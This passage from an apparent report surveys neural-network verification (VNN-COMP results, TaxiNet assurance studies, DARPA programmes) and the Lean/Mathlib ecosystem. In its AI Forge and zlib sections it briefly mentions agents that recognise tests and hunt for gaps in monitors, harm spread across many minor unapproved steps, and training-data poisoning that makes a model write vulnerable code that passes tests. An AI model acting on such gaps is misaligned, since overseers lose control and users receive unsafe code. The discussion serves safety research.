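| 9 | SuperSimple | RWTH Aachen University | 1,551 (46%) | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | University of New South Wales | 1,558 (46%) | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | Stony Brook University | 1,378 (41%) | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | IIT Gandhinagar | 559 (17%) | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | None | 254 (8%) | 955 |

The winner also solved all 245 problems in the extended track. Agate's poor result came mainly from a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples.

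Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak had Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code write the verifier Vibecheck over two months, and it beat tools that research groups had developed for years. Vibecheck used mostly known techniques, which suggests that the knowledge needed to build a strong verifier is now widely available and that expert programming time is less of an obstacle than it was.

Many of the problems behind the 94 per cent figure are easy. Almost a third come from the text-classifier benchmark, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters, and the two best tools solved all of these. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that tries a standard attack and then computes bounds without splitting, still solves 46 per cent of the problems. The hard problems are in a few benchmarks. On networks trained specifically to be robust, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60.

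The figure is also a poor measure of progress since earlier years, because the benchmarks change every time and developers tune their tools to the current ones. Brix, Müller and colleagues proposed keeping one difficult benchmark from each year so that results could be compared over time, and the organizers still list this as an idea for the future.

### When verifiers disagree

Most of the problems have no known answer, so the organizers need a rule for contradictory results. In 2021 they took a majority vote, but several tools with the same flaw can outvote one that is right. Since 2022, a tool that reports a violation has had to supply the input that causes it, and the organizers run the network on that input to check the violation.

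This rule settles disputes fairly, but tools submit no evidence with a claimed proof, so the organizers can detect a false one only if another tool finds a counterexample, which they can check directly. In 2024 the α,β-CROWN team discovered that the competition version of Marabou was unsound on vision transformers, which are image networks with the same basic architecture as language models. Marabou had passed the problems to the commercial optimizer Gurobi, which could report that no counterexample existed where the developers expected one.

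Something similar could have happened unnoticed in 2026. On the vision-transformer benchmark, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems and α,β-CROWN for 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but its result needs independent confirmation. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all problems for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere.

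One remedy is to test tools on networks with planted counterexamples, as the α,β-CROWN team does in SoundnessBench. Standard attacks rarely find these counterexamples. In 2026, NeuralSAT received eight penalties on the benchmark's 60 problems. α,β-CROWN, that year's winner, received its only penalty of the year on the same benchmark.

Rounding causes subtler disagreements. Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but computers round them, and Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found counterexamples that worked on one machine and failed on another. They scored that year's results under two rules, counting 62 wrong answers when a counterexample had to violate the specification exactly and 495 when it could miss by up to a millionth. Most of these came from SobolBox, which samples inputs and so cannot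 give proofs, but the total for the other tools also rose, from 7 to 58. α,β-CROWN had no wrong answers under either rule.

The organizers changed the rule in 2026 because a tolerance can cause a property that holds to be judged as failing. A counterexample whose output falls short of violating the property by up to 0.0001 still earns full points, but it no longer counts against a tool that reported a proof.

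A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not apply to the program that runs the network, because the program rounds numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing techniques cannot rule out faults in a network's software, and presents 912 test problems in C that include rounding. The largest network among them has 170,000 parameters.

### Proofs that a second program can check

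A verifier that supplied a certificate with each proof would not need to be trusted. For the network with two inputs, a certificate is short. If y exceeded 3 when both units are active, 2x₁ would exceed 3. But x₁ ≤ 1, and a checker that multiplies this inequality by 2 gets 2x₁ ≤ 2, a contradiction. The certificate for this case is the multiplier 2. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

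A certificate for a whole network is the tree of cases with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. The checker only has to multiply, add and confirm that no case is missing. The drawback is size, since a proof with a million cases needs a million lists.

Omri Isac, Katz and others published a method for producing proofs of this kind in 2022. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues then wrote a checker for Marabou's proofs in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in proof assistant, which let them prove properties of the checker itself. NeuralSAT's developers have also published a way to generate and check proofs. VNN-COMP does not require certificates yet, and its organizers called requiring them a "longer term goal" in both 2025 and 2026. Until it does, the case for trusting Vibecheck rests on good evidence from testing rather than on proof, since it made no detected errors in 3,373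 problems.

If the results were imported into a proof assistant such as Lean, they could become one step in a proof about a whole vehicle. Daggitt (2026) explains in a set of slides why the obvious way of doing this fails. Even a small modern network has tens of millions of parameters, and writing it down may crash the proof assistant. PyTorch, which most researchers use to build networks, also has more than 3,500 types of operation, and each would need a precise definition.

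### How large a network can they verify?

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters that has been included since 2022. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the network's properties, which cover image changes ranging from a single pixel to tiny changes across the whole image.

The leading AI companies do not publish the size of their models, but older and open models indicate the scale. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, nearly 1,300 times as many as VGG-16. Kimi K2, an open Chinese model from 2025, has about a trillion, more than 7,000 times as many as VGG-16.

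The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers in the competition have at most 76,000 parameters, two or three layers, and a design simplified to make verification easier. The specification allows each colour value to change by up to 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. α,β-CROWN still failed on 77 of the 200 problems, though the benchmark leaves out the easiest ones. Transformers are hard to verify because they multiply computed values by one another, and straight lines enclose a product less tightly than a ReLU. On another benchmark, of traffic-sign networks with up to 1.8 million parameters, no tool proved any of the required properties. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 problems, and the other 9 remain unsolved.

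*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to show that a real language model, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from 2019, keeps the same most likely next token (roughly, the next word) when the numbers that represent the input text change slightly. At one size of change, the method certified 40 per cent of 50 samples. But some of its first error margins were too small, and the researchers had to double the margins before they found no more contradictions in tests. Margins chosen this way do not amount to a proof, and even a valid proof would guarantee only a single next token for inputs close to one piece of text.

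Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen used current methods to train classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. One classified about 57 per cent of the photographs correctly and was provably robust to changes of up to 8/255 in each colour value on 35 per cent. For changes of up to 2/255, the figures were 84 and 66 per cent. Ordinary networks classify more than 95 per cent of the same photographs correctly, but without any guarantee of robustness.

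### The objection to small perturbations

At least 8 of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 test whether a network's answer stays the same when an image's pixels change slightly. Critics object that this has little to do with safety. A self-driving car is less likely to meet carefully chosen pixel noise than fog, a damaged sign or an unfamiliar vehicle, which change an image far more than any verifier allows for. The guarantee also covers only small changes to particular labelled images, and a new image from the road may not be close to any of them.

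Researchers in the field partly accept this. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* deliberately calls what the tools check "properties" rather than "specifications". Brix, Müller and colleagues defend the research by arguing that small perturbations do occur, both by chance and through attacks. This is a reasonable answer for a system with determined opponents, such as a malware detector, but it does not address the problem of the fog.

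Verifiers can also prove other kinds of properties. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole ranges of speeds and positions, and aviation experts can understand them without knowing anything about neural networks. In other benchmarks, the verifier checks whether a network's plan for a power grid stays within the limits of the transmission lines, or whether a controller keeps a drone stable. These properties can be specified because the networks' inputs are a few physical quantities rather than the pixels of a camera image.

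Some groups have tried to describe realistic changes to images instead, with limited success so far. The MetaRoom benchmark tests changes in a robot's view as its camera moves. The tools solve 99 of its 100 problems, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another benchmark uses a second neural network to generate distorted versions of handwritten digits. The proof covers every distortion the second network can produce, so its realism depends on how realistic those distortions are.

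The text-classifier benchmark, safeNLP, is the most relevant to chatbots. Marco Casadio and colleagues, who created it, want to guarantee that a small classifier recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, or asks for medical advice, however the user phrases the question. Once verified, such a classifier could screen the inputs of a much larger system. To build the specification, Casadio and colleagues rephrase each sentence in many ways, convert each version into a point with 30 coordinates, and draw the smallest box that contains all the points. The classifier must give the right answer for every point in the box.

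The best tools proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. Some counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. Phrasings that the authors did not think of may also fall outside the box. The proof starts from the 30 numbers, so it does not cover the larger language model that produces them.

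## US defence programmes for assured autonomy and learning systems, 2017–2026

A proof about a neural network applies only to the parameters the network had at the time of the proof, so it no longer holds once the network learns in use and those parameters change. Military certification had no way to handle such changes. According to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, existing methods assumed that a system stops learning once it enters service.

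DARPA began its Assured Autonomy programme in 2017 to replace one-off certification with "continual assurance". Engineers first use proofs and tests to build a provisional assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Monitors then track the system while it operates, and the case is updated with what they detect.

*ReSonAte* (2021) shows how an assurance argument can change while a vehicle is moving, using a method for estimating risk during operation. Suppose the assurance case for an undersea vehicle includes the claim that the risk of a collision stays below some limit. The software re-estimates this risk as conditions change. If the risk exceeds the limit, the claim no longer holds and the vehicle surfaces, whereas a self-driving car would stop. This approach needs no proof about the neural network, provided the vehicle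 can reach a safe state in time.

### Testing a network that steers an aircraft

The best-documented test case is TaxiNet, an experimental network that Boeing developed to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centre line. A camera on the wing supplies colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers each. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line, and an ordinary controller uses these estimates to steer. Boeing wanted the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the line, a requirement on its position rather than on the pixels.

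In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used a flight simulator to search for runs in which the aircraft failed to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there until the end of the 30-second run. They varied the time of day, the weather and the aircraft's starting position, which could be up to 8 metres off the centreline. Boeing did not tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they had to find the gaps in the training data themselves.

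It managed this in only 55 per cent of more than 4,000 runs. It did badly in the dim light of early morning, at an intersection where another runway interrupted the markings and, surprisingly, on clear afternoons, when the runway was bright and easy to see. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow crossed the picture in the afternoon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon swings in performance disappeared. When they gave the controller the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimate, all the failures disappeared, so errors in the network's estimates had caused them all.

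They then trained new versions on simulated images.

| Version of TaxiNet | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Trained on randomly varied conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Trained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Trained with extra images of the trouble spots | 86% | 0.5% |

Fremont and colleagues wrote that a 14 per cent failure rate was clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was only a prototype. Although their title includes the word "formal", they tested the network by searching systematically for violations of a precise specification, and did not prove that any version of it was safe.

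### Proving the software around the network

Collins Aerospace, working with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, assumed that the TaxiNet network would sometimes be wrong. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) starts from the aviation certification rule that developers must show that software does what its requirements state and nothing else. Developers normally do this by tracing each piece of code to a requirement, which is impossible for a trained network. The Collins team therefore placed TaxiNet inside a larger system that can overrule it.

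Three monitors estimate the aircraft's position by conventional methods. One adds up velocities from GPS, another detects the centre line in the camera image, and the third adds up accelerations from inertial sensors. A selector picks the most reliable estimate, and a contingency manager uses it to command normal speed, slow speed or a halt. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, so slowing down can give the estimates time to improve and avoid a needless stop on the runway.

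The engineers generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that each meets its specification. They proved nothing about the network, which is only monitored. The proofs also cannot establish that the GPS is accurate or that the brakes work as expected. They show that the aircraft receives the right command for the available estimates, but not that it stays on the runway.

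To provoke failures, the team trained one version of TaxiNet only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened both times and kept the aircraft safe. *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes how DARPA also tried some of the programme's methods on a small real aircraft. The aircraft detected an obstacle and steered around it, and it stopped when its camera view was obscured. DARPA reported these successes without giving the number of trials or failures.

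The main doubt about this design, raised by Cofer, is whether the monitors and the backup are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing they are, because GPS measures position directly, but a network is less necessary when a simple instrument can do the whole job. For tasks that only a network can do, such as recognising an unfamiliar object on the runway, there may be no simple monitor to check it.

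### Putting a number on the risk

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) analysed the whole aircraft without examining the network's 24 layers. They replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often the network makes each kind of mistake, measured on 11,108 images. For example, when the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the network got this right in 67.5 per cent of images and judged that the aircraft was pointing left in 30.4 per cent. A program called a model checker then adds up the probabilities of all sequences of events that end in failure, defined as straying more than 8 metres from the centre line or turning more than 35 degrees away from it.

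The chance of failure within two steering decisions can be worked out by hand from their tables. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. Errors in the network's estimates make the controller steer right with probability 0.27. The aircraft is then right of the line and pointing right, and the controller mistakenly steers right again with probability 0.037. In this simplified model, a second right turn always takes the aircraft past 35 degrees, which counts as a failure. The chance of failing this way is therefore 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1 per cent, and the chance of two wrong left turns adds almost nothing to it.

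The researchers also added a guard that rejects an image if the network's internal activity matches a pattern associated with errors. After a rejection, the system takes another picture, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row. About 82 per cent of the images passed the guard, and the network's accuracy on these rose from 62 to 66 per cent for position and from 70 to 76 per cent for heading. In the example, the chance of failure falls to 0.24 × 0.018, or about 0.4 per cent.

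Under the model, the chance of ten rejections in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about one in 30 million. This assumes that each picture is an independent draw, but pictures taken moments apart share the same fog or glare, so the real chance is probably much higher. The analysis also assumes, as Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge, that the images the aircraft will meet come from the same distribution as the test images, even though Assured Autonomy was supposed to deal with changing conditions. The network did not learn during operation in any of these taxiing studies, so they tested the response to unfamiliar surroundings more than to continued learning.

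### Results on land, under water and in the air

HRL Laboratories worked with the US Army on a small off-road vehicle, the Polaris MRZR. According to DARPA, HRL combined mathematical models that had computer-checked safety proofs with a monitor that measured how far the vehicle departed from the models. The monitor is essential because the proofs apply to the vehicle only while its behaviour matches the models. The vehicle followed a planned path around obstacles, using a verified method to separate the ground from other objects in its laser scans.

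Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an undersea vehicle that inspected seabed equipment without a map. DARPA reported that the vehicle needed significantly less time and energy for its mission. This performance gain doesn't show how much safer the vehicle became.

In the second phase, engineers at Collins and Boeing used the verifier Marabou to examine a network that Boeing had trained to steer an aircraft away from others. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, reports that the aircraft always turns away from another one flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But the engineers also found that it doesn't turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. In the accompanying demonstration, a run-time system assessed the network's plan and switched to a backup planner when necessary, even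 when the team deliberately used a defective network.

Cofer concluded that networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could already be candidates for the strictest level of aviation certification, if developers could justify the absence of unintended behaviour. Networks that process images could not yet meet that standard.

### How DARPA judges a programme

DARPA divides its programmes into phases and tests the work at the end of each. The first phase of Assured Autonomy lasted 18 months. Boeing, Northrop Grumman and an Army research centre supplied the vehicles and set the problems, while other teams developed the methods. This gave researchers requirements they had not chosen, such as the 1.5-metre one. But Boeing had also built TaxiNet, and its employees co-wrote papers about the system, so the arrangement was less independent than the one in HACMS, which used a professional red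 team.

Later programmes separate these roles in other ways. In AIQ, the programme on mathematical guarantees, some teams develop theory and others test it on AI models. NJIT's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* adds that a government team helps test the programme's central hypothesis. For the mathematics programme expMath, DARPA (2025) told applicants that they would need research with human subjects to meet its speed target, ideally within a year. This is presumably because the target concerns how much faster mathematicians work with AI, which proofs alone cannot show.

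### The programmes that followed

SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, BAE Systems (2024), Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) and UCLA (2026) each give the size of a single contract award, which indicates the scale of one team's work rather than a programme's budget.

| Programme | Launch | Aim | Example of funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANSR | 2022 | Combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning | $5.4 million to SRI |
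| PROVERS | 2023 | Let ordinary software engineers use proof tools | $6 million to BAE Systems |
| AIQ | 2024 | Guarantee what an AI model can do | $3.7 million to Kitware |
| expMath | 2025 | Speed up pure mathematics with AI | $5 million to UCLA |
| CLARA | 2026 | Build automated reasoning into machine learning | No award size published |
| AI Forge | 2026 | Fund university research on interpretability, control and robustness | $750,000 to $3 million or more per project |

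ANSR responds to the weakness that TaxiNet exposed. When DARPA (2022) launched the programme, it explained that networks cope with messy images but are hard to assure, while systems based on explicit rules are easier to assure but cope badly with uncertainty. A reconnaissance drone, for example, might use a network to pick out vehicles in camera images and explicit rules to decide where it may fly. Properties of the rules can be proved, but the rules still depend on the network detecting the vehicles.

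Potomac Officers Club's *DARPA Names Teams to Undertake Artificial Intelligence Assurance Projects* lists four teams and three phases. In DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023), programme manager Alvaro Velasquez describes trust as confidence in a system's ability "to perform an underspecified task". This standard is demanding for a proof-based programme because a proof needs a precise specification. At best, ANSR can prove that a system stays within certain limits and collect other evidence that it will act sensibly within them.

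PROVERS is the most direct successor to HACMS. It aims to reduce the effort of keeping proofs up to date, which the seL4 developers had found to be high. DARPA's *PROVERS* describes tools meant to guide engineers towards designs that are easy to prove and to make proofs easier to repair. ExecutiveGov reports that the programme is planned to run for 42 months in three phases.

Collins leads one of the teams, whose partners include Carnegie Mellon University and Proofcraft, a company that works on seL4. In *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)*, Cofer (2024) says the goal is adoption by defence manufacturers in their normal development processes. PROVERS concerns conventional software, so it will not show that a neural network is safe, but it could make the monitors and isolation software around one easier to verify.

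AIQ addresses large AI models more directly. DARPA (2024) observed that a chatbot may give a different answer when someone rewords a question or reorders its words, so a good test score does not guarantee good answers to similar questions. The programme's hypothesis is that mathematics and better measurement can establish when a capability will appear, when it won't, and why. Kitware leads the testing and is building an evaluation toolkit named MAGNET. Even if the hypothesis is right, a guarantee that a model can do a task would not rule out harmful behaviour.

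DARPA's expMath programme aims to build an AI "co-author" that can break a mathematical problem into parts, translate informal arguments into a form a computer can check, and propose useful new ideas. UCLA's team includes the mathematician Terence Tao. DARPA has restricted the programme to pure mathematics, so any benefit to software or AI safety would be indirect. Within months of UCLA's announcement in 2026, Anthropic's agents had proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Progress in automated translation into checkable proofs therefore depends less on DARPA's money, but it is still unclear whether AI can help mathematicians find good abstractions.

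In its CLARA programme, DARPA criticises the common practice of attaching reasoning tools to a language model, because the resulting system usually has weak assurance. CLARA's teams are to integrate reasoning and learning from the start and release their software as open source. In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, Grosof (2026) classifies the programme as exploratory basic research. DARPA (2026) planned to make awards on 16 June 2026 and begin work on 22 June, so the research had been under way for at most half a year by December.

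### What reached military use

Assured Autonomy mainly produced public tools, demonstrations and papers. DARPA tested the methods on military equipment such as the MRZR, but programme manager Sandeep Neema said after the first phase that important work remained before anyone could deploy them. PROVERS has the clearest path into military products because defence contractors are developing its tools for their own engineers. ANSR, AIQ and CLARA are further from use because their researchers are still trying to establish which guarantees are possible.

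This work has also extended to civil aviation. Collins worked with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency on a 2023 report that proposed formal methods as a way to meet some certification requirements for machine learning. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing has demonstrated automated taxiing on a Cessna Caravan in a joint project with the agency. The project is meant to help establish what regulators should require, so it may influence practice even if no airline uses TaxiNet.

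### Do defence programmes help to prevent loss of control?

One objection to relying on defence research is that the military has a different goal. DARPA justified Assured Autonomy partly on the grounds that systems that need substantial operator involvement severely limit "operational gains". Better assurance would let operators step back, but people worried about losing control of AI often want humans to keep more authority. A system that reliably follows its operator's orders may also be dangerous to other people.

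The technical problem also differs. TaxiNet fails because it misreads a shadow, and it has no reason to hide the mistake, whereas a capable AI agent might recognise that it is being tested or look for gaps in its monitors. Distance from a centre line is easy to measure, but there is no comparable measure of whether an agent is pursuing its operator's intended goal.

DARPA and the US National Science Foundation launched AI Forge on 1 June 2026, working with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The launch announcement, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), describes 15 research challenges and a forum of universities, companies and government that was due to start that summer. Representatives of eight leading AI companies helped choose the challenges. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the programme as a way to get alignment research into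 government and military systems. It also says projects are planned to last up to one year.

The research agenda, also titled *AI Forge* (2026), covers many concerns that Assured Autonomy left out, including models that learn the wrong goal, tests for deception, and agents that behave differently when they recognise a test. One challenge is to build "provably secure-by-construction sandboxes", assuming that the agent inside may not be trustworthy. As with the Linux compartment on the HACMS quadcopter, the proof would concern what the agent can reach rather than its motives.

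Most of the agenda calls for strong evidence rather than proof. DARPA notes that checking every action beforehand could make a system too slow, and suggests requiring advance approval only for high-stakes actions, with later checks or statistical audits for the rest. An agent could then do serious harm through many steps that each look minor, none of which would need advance approval. Several challenges also require that safeguards not degrade "mission performance", which could rule out a slow but safer design.

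The agenda also returns to systems that learn in the field. DARPA now argues that the military benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks, and wants methods to stop an enemy from corrupting a system through the data it learns from. This is still an open research problem nine years after Assured Autonomy began.

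## Lean, Mathlib and the organizations that maintain them, 2013–2026

DARPA has funded many proof tools, but the companies that train AI to write proofs have mostly chosen Lean. Leonardo de Moura started it at Microsoft Research in 2013 and is still its chief architect. Lean is free and open source. It is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, so one file can hold a program and a proof about that program.

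### How Lean checks a proof

Programming languages use types to prevent mistakes. The number 3 has the type "natural number", so a function that expects a list will not accept it. Lean extends this idea to mathematics by treating each statement as a type and each proof of it as a term of that type. To prove a statement, you write a term, and Lean's kernel checks that it has the right type.

This theorem, with its complete proof, shows that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true:

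```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line introduces two propositions, p and q, and a proof h of "p and q". The goal, "q and p", comes after the last colon. The second line is the proof. h.right is the part of h that proves q, and h.left the part that proves p. The function And.intro takes proofs of two statements and returns a proof of both, in that order.

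The kernel works out the type of the second line, starting with its innermost terms. Since h.right has type q and h.left has type p, the whole term has type q ∧ p. This matches the goal, so the kernel accepts the proof. The kernel would reject And.intro h.left h.right because its type is p ∧ q.

A finite term can also cover infinitely many cases. A proof that every natural number n has some property is a function that takes n and returns a proof that n has the property. The kernel checks this function's type once, without trying it on particular numbers. For some statements the kernel also has to calculate. To check that 2 + 2 = 4, it evaluates both sides and compares the results.

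Most people use tactics, which are programs that build such terms for them, rather than writing the terms by hand. One of the newest tactics, grind, records known facts on what the Lean FRO calls a virtual whiteboard, merges expressions it has shown to be equal, and combines several methods of reasoning to finish the proof. A bug in a tactic may waste a user's time, but it can't make Lean accept a false theorem, because the kernel still checks the term.

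### Mathlib and its review queue

Volunteers started Mathlib in 2017. It is a single library, so everyone uses the same definition of a prime number or a continuous function, and a theorem from one field can serve as a step in another. The Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library, counted more than 1.9 million lines and over 500 contributors in its roadmap for the year from October 2025. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) gave over 200,000 theorems and 750 contributors. Anthropic reported that its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was more than five times as long as Mathlib, so the library had at most about 2.6 million lines by August 2026.

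Shared definitions make new results easier to trust. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, point out that the Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, which leaves little room to rig the statement. If the AI had supplied its own definition, people would have had to check that definition too.

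Anyone can propose an addition to Mathlib. Lean first rebuilds the library with the change, which automatically exposes invalid proofs. Reviewers then assess what Lean's kernel cannot check: whether a definition captures the intended idea, whether a theorem is general enough to be useful, whether the library already has it, and whether others will be able to maintain the proof. Contributions queue for this review. The Mathlib Initiative aims for a response within a week in 90 per cent of review rounds, but a contribution can go through many rounds, so it may take months to enter the library even if reviewers meet the target.

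AI makes the queue worse because it produces proofs much faster than people can review them. The version of the Fermat proof that Anthropic checked in August has 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas. Anthropic says it is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept. Reading the theorem statements alone, at five minutes each, would take about 2,460 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. Someone would have to do this before other mathematicians could comfortably build on the other theorems, though it isn't necessary for trusting that Fermat's Last Theorem is true.

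The Lean FRO is trying another arrangement in a separate library, Tau Ceti. Mathematicians choose the targets, AI agents write the proofs, and AI reviewers judge each contribution against published criteria. This removes the wait for human review, but the kernel cannot detect a bad definition that an AI reviewer has approved.

### The donors and their money

For its first decade, Lean relied on a few industrial researchers and many volunteers. On 25 July 2023, the Lean FRO (2023) announced itself as a nonprofit with a five-year mission and support from Simons Foundation International, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Richard Merkin. It belongs to Convergent Research, which sets up focused research organizations. By February 2026, the Lean FRO had a team of 20.

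The largest published sums since then have come from Alex Gerko and XTX Markets, the trading firm he founded. In July 2025, Gerko gave $10 million to the Lean FRO and Mathlib. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that runs programmes for donors, used Mathlib's share to set up the Mathlib Initiative.

Renaissance Philanthropy also runs the AI for Math Fund, which pays for tools, datasets and research that help mathematicians use AI. XTX Markets started it in December 2024 with $9.2 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Billionaire Gerko’s XTX Markets Pours Millions Into AI for Math* (2024). The fund received 280 proposals, and XTX doubled its commitment to $18 million because so many were good, according to the University of Cambridge, one of the recipients. In September 2025 the fund announced grants of up to $1 million each to 29 projects. Renaissance Philanthropy and XTX have since announced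 another $13 million.

These gifts total about $41 million. They have funded work that customers were unlikely to pay for, but they have also made Lean, Mathlib and many of the researchers who use them heavily dependent on one donor.

### Which promises the Lean FRO kept

The Lean FRO publishes its plans, so anyone can compare them with what it delivered. The table lists its promises for the year to July 2026 alongside their status in its next roadmap, which begins in September 2026.

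| Promise for July 2026 | Position in the next roadmap |
|---|---|
| Produce PDFs and interactive web pages from one source | Done |
| First version of Lean that runs entirely in a web browser | In beta testing with outside users |
| Sample code for using Lean from Python | Public, but with limited functions |
| New notation for programs that makes proofs about them easier | Still to be completed |
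| Release candidate for version 1.0 of the standard library, fully specified and verified | Basic modules still to move "close to stabilization" |
| Code formatter in the editor | Still to ship |
| Compiler support for faster memory use through stack allocation | Design under way, with implementation to start in 2027 |

The unfinished standard library matters most for verified software, since every Lean program uses it and a bug there can undermine proofs that depend on it. The slow compiler matters more to a company that wants to replace C code than to a mathematician, who may never run a compiled program.

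Some of the delay comes from a change of priorities. The Lean FRO now plans six months at a time because the field changes too quickly for yearly plans. It has also decided not to build a debugger, despite repeated requests, because AI agents are already good at finding bugs. It is turning lean-beam, the software through which AI agents use Lean, into a supported product.

### When the five years end

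The Lean FRO's mission runs until mid-2028, and Convergent Research's *Lean FRO* leaves open who will pay for Lean after that. If the money ran out, the code and the volunteers who write most of Mathlib would still be available, but a paid team that can respond quickly would be hard to replace. When a user reported a dangerous kernel bug in July 2026, the developers had a fix within an hour, which volunteers might manage once but could not be relied on to repeat.

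Companies that depend on Lean are the obvious source of money. The latest roadmap already mentions "customers", and de Moura (2026), in the slides *Lean*, lists Amazon's cloud division as a second employer. But de Moura also argues that the same company should not supply both the AI that writes code and the system that verifies it, because of the conflict of interest, and that no single vendor should control the verification platform. If Lean were funded mainly by one AI company, it would not meet these conditions, even if its code stayed open. Several competing companies could share the cost, but they would need to agree on what to maintain, and the least profitable tasks, such as checking the proof checker itself, are the easiest to neglect.

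### The zlib port and what it proved

Lean matters for AI safety partly because AI now writes so much software. De Moura warns that someone who poisons a model's training data could make it write code with vulnerabilities designed to pass the tests. If people write the specification independently of the AI, a proof can rule out any flaw that the specification covers. For example, encryption code may pass every test yet take slightly longer for some keys than for others, which lets an attacker work out the key from the timing. A proof that the running time does not depend on the key would rule this out, but only if the specification includes that requirement.

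The Lean FRO's port of zlib was the first prominent demonstration with widely used software. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the FRO, had Claude do the port with little guidance and no special tools or training. Claude wrote a readable version in Lean, ran it against zlib's existing tests, and then stated and proved theorems about it. When de Moura described the project in February 2026, work was still under way to write a faster version and prove it equivalent to the first.

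The main theorem can be written as

decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) = ok(d)

for every sequence of bytes d shorter than 1,073,741,824 bytes (one gigabyte) and every compression level ℓ. The "ok" means that decompression succeeds as well as returning the right data. The size limit has nothing to do with the compression format. Lean has to know that a function will finish, and Claude ensured this with a counter, known as fuel, that decreases as the program runs. The limit guarantees that the fuel lasts. De Moura expects that a human engineer would have removed it.

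The theorem concerns only files that the same program compressed. If the compressor and decompressor both implemented the zlib format with the same error, the decompressor could still restore those files perfectly but fail on files compressed by other programs. The ordinary tests cover that risk.

A further limit is that proofs about Lean code assume that Lean's runtime, which is written in C++, works. No such proof could have revealed the bug that an AI agent later found in the runtime. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* explains that the runtime adds 24 bytes of bookkeeping to the size of each array it creates. Computers store such sizes as numbers below 2⁶⁴, and larger results start again from zero. A malicious 156-byte archive could request an array of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. Adding 24 gave 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wrapped around to 23, so the runtime set aside only 23 bytes and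 the program then tried to read in far more data than would fit.

Most existing software is not in Lean, and rewriting it all would be slow even with AI. Signal Shot, a joint project of the messaging service Signal, the nonprofit Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO, instead aims to verify Signal's protocol and its existing code in the language Rust. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust into Lean. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) used such tools to verify cryptographic code already in production, and AI systems from two companies supplied the remaining proofs. This approach lets engineers keep their code, but they also have to trust the translation, because a mistake in it could produce a correct proof about a slightly different program.

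### Proofs that nobody had read

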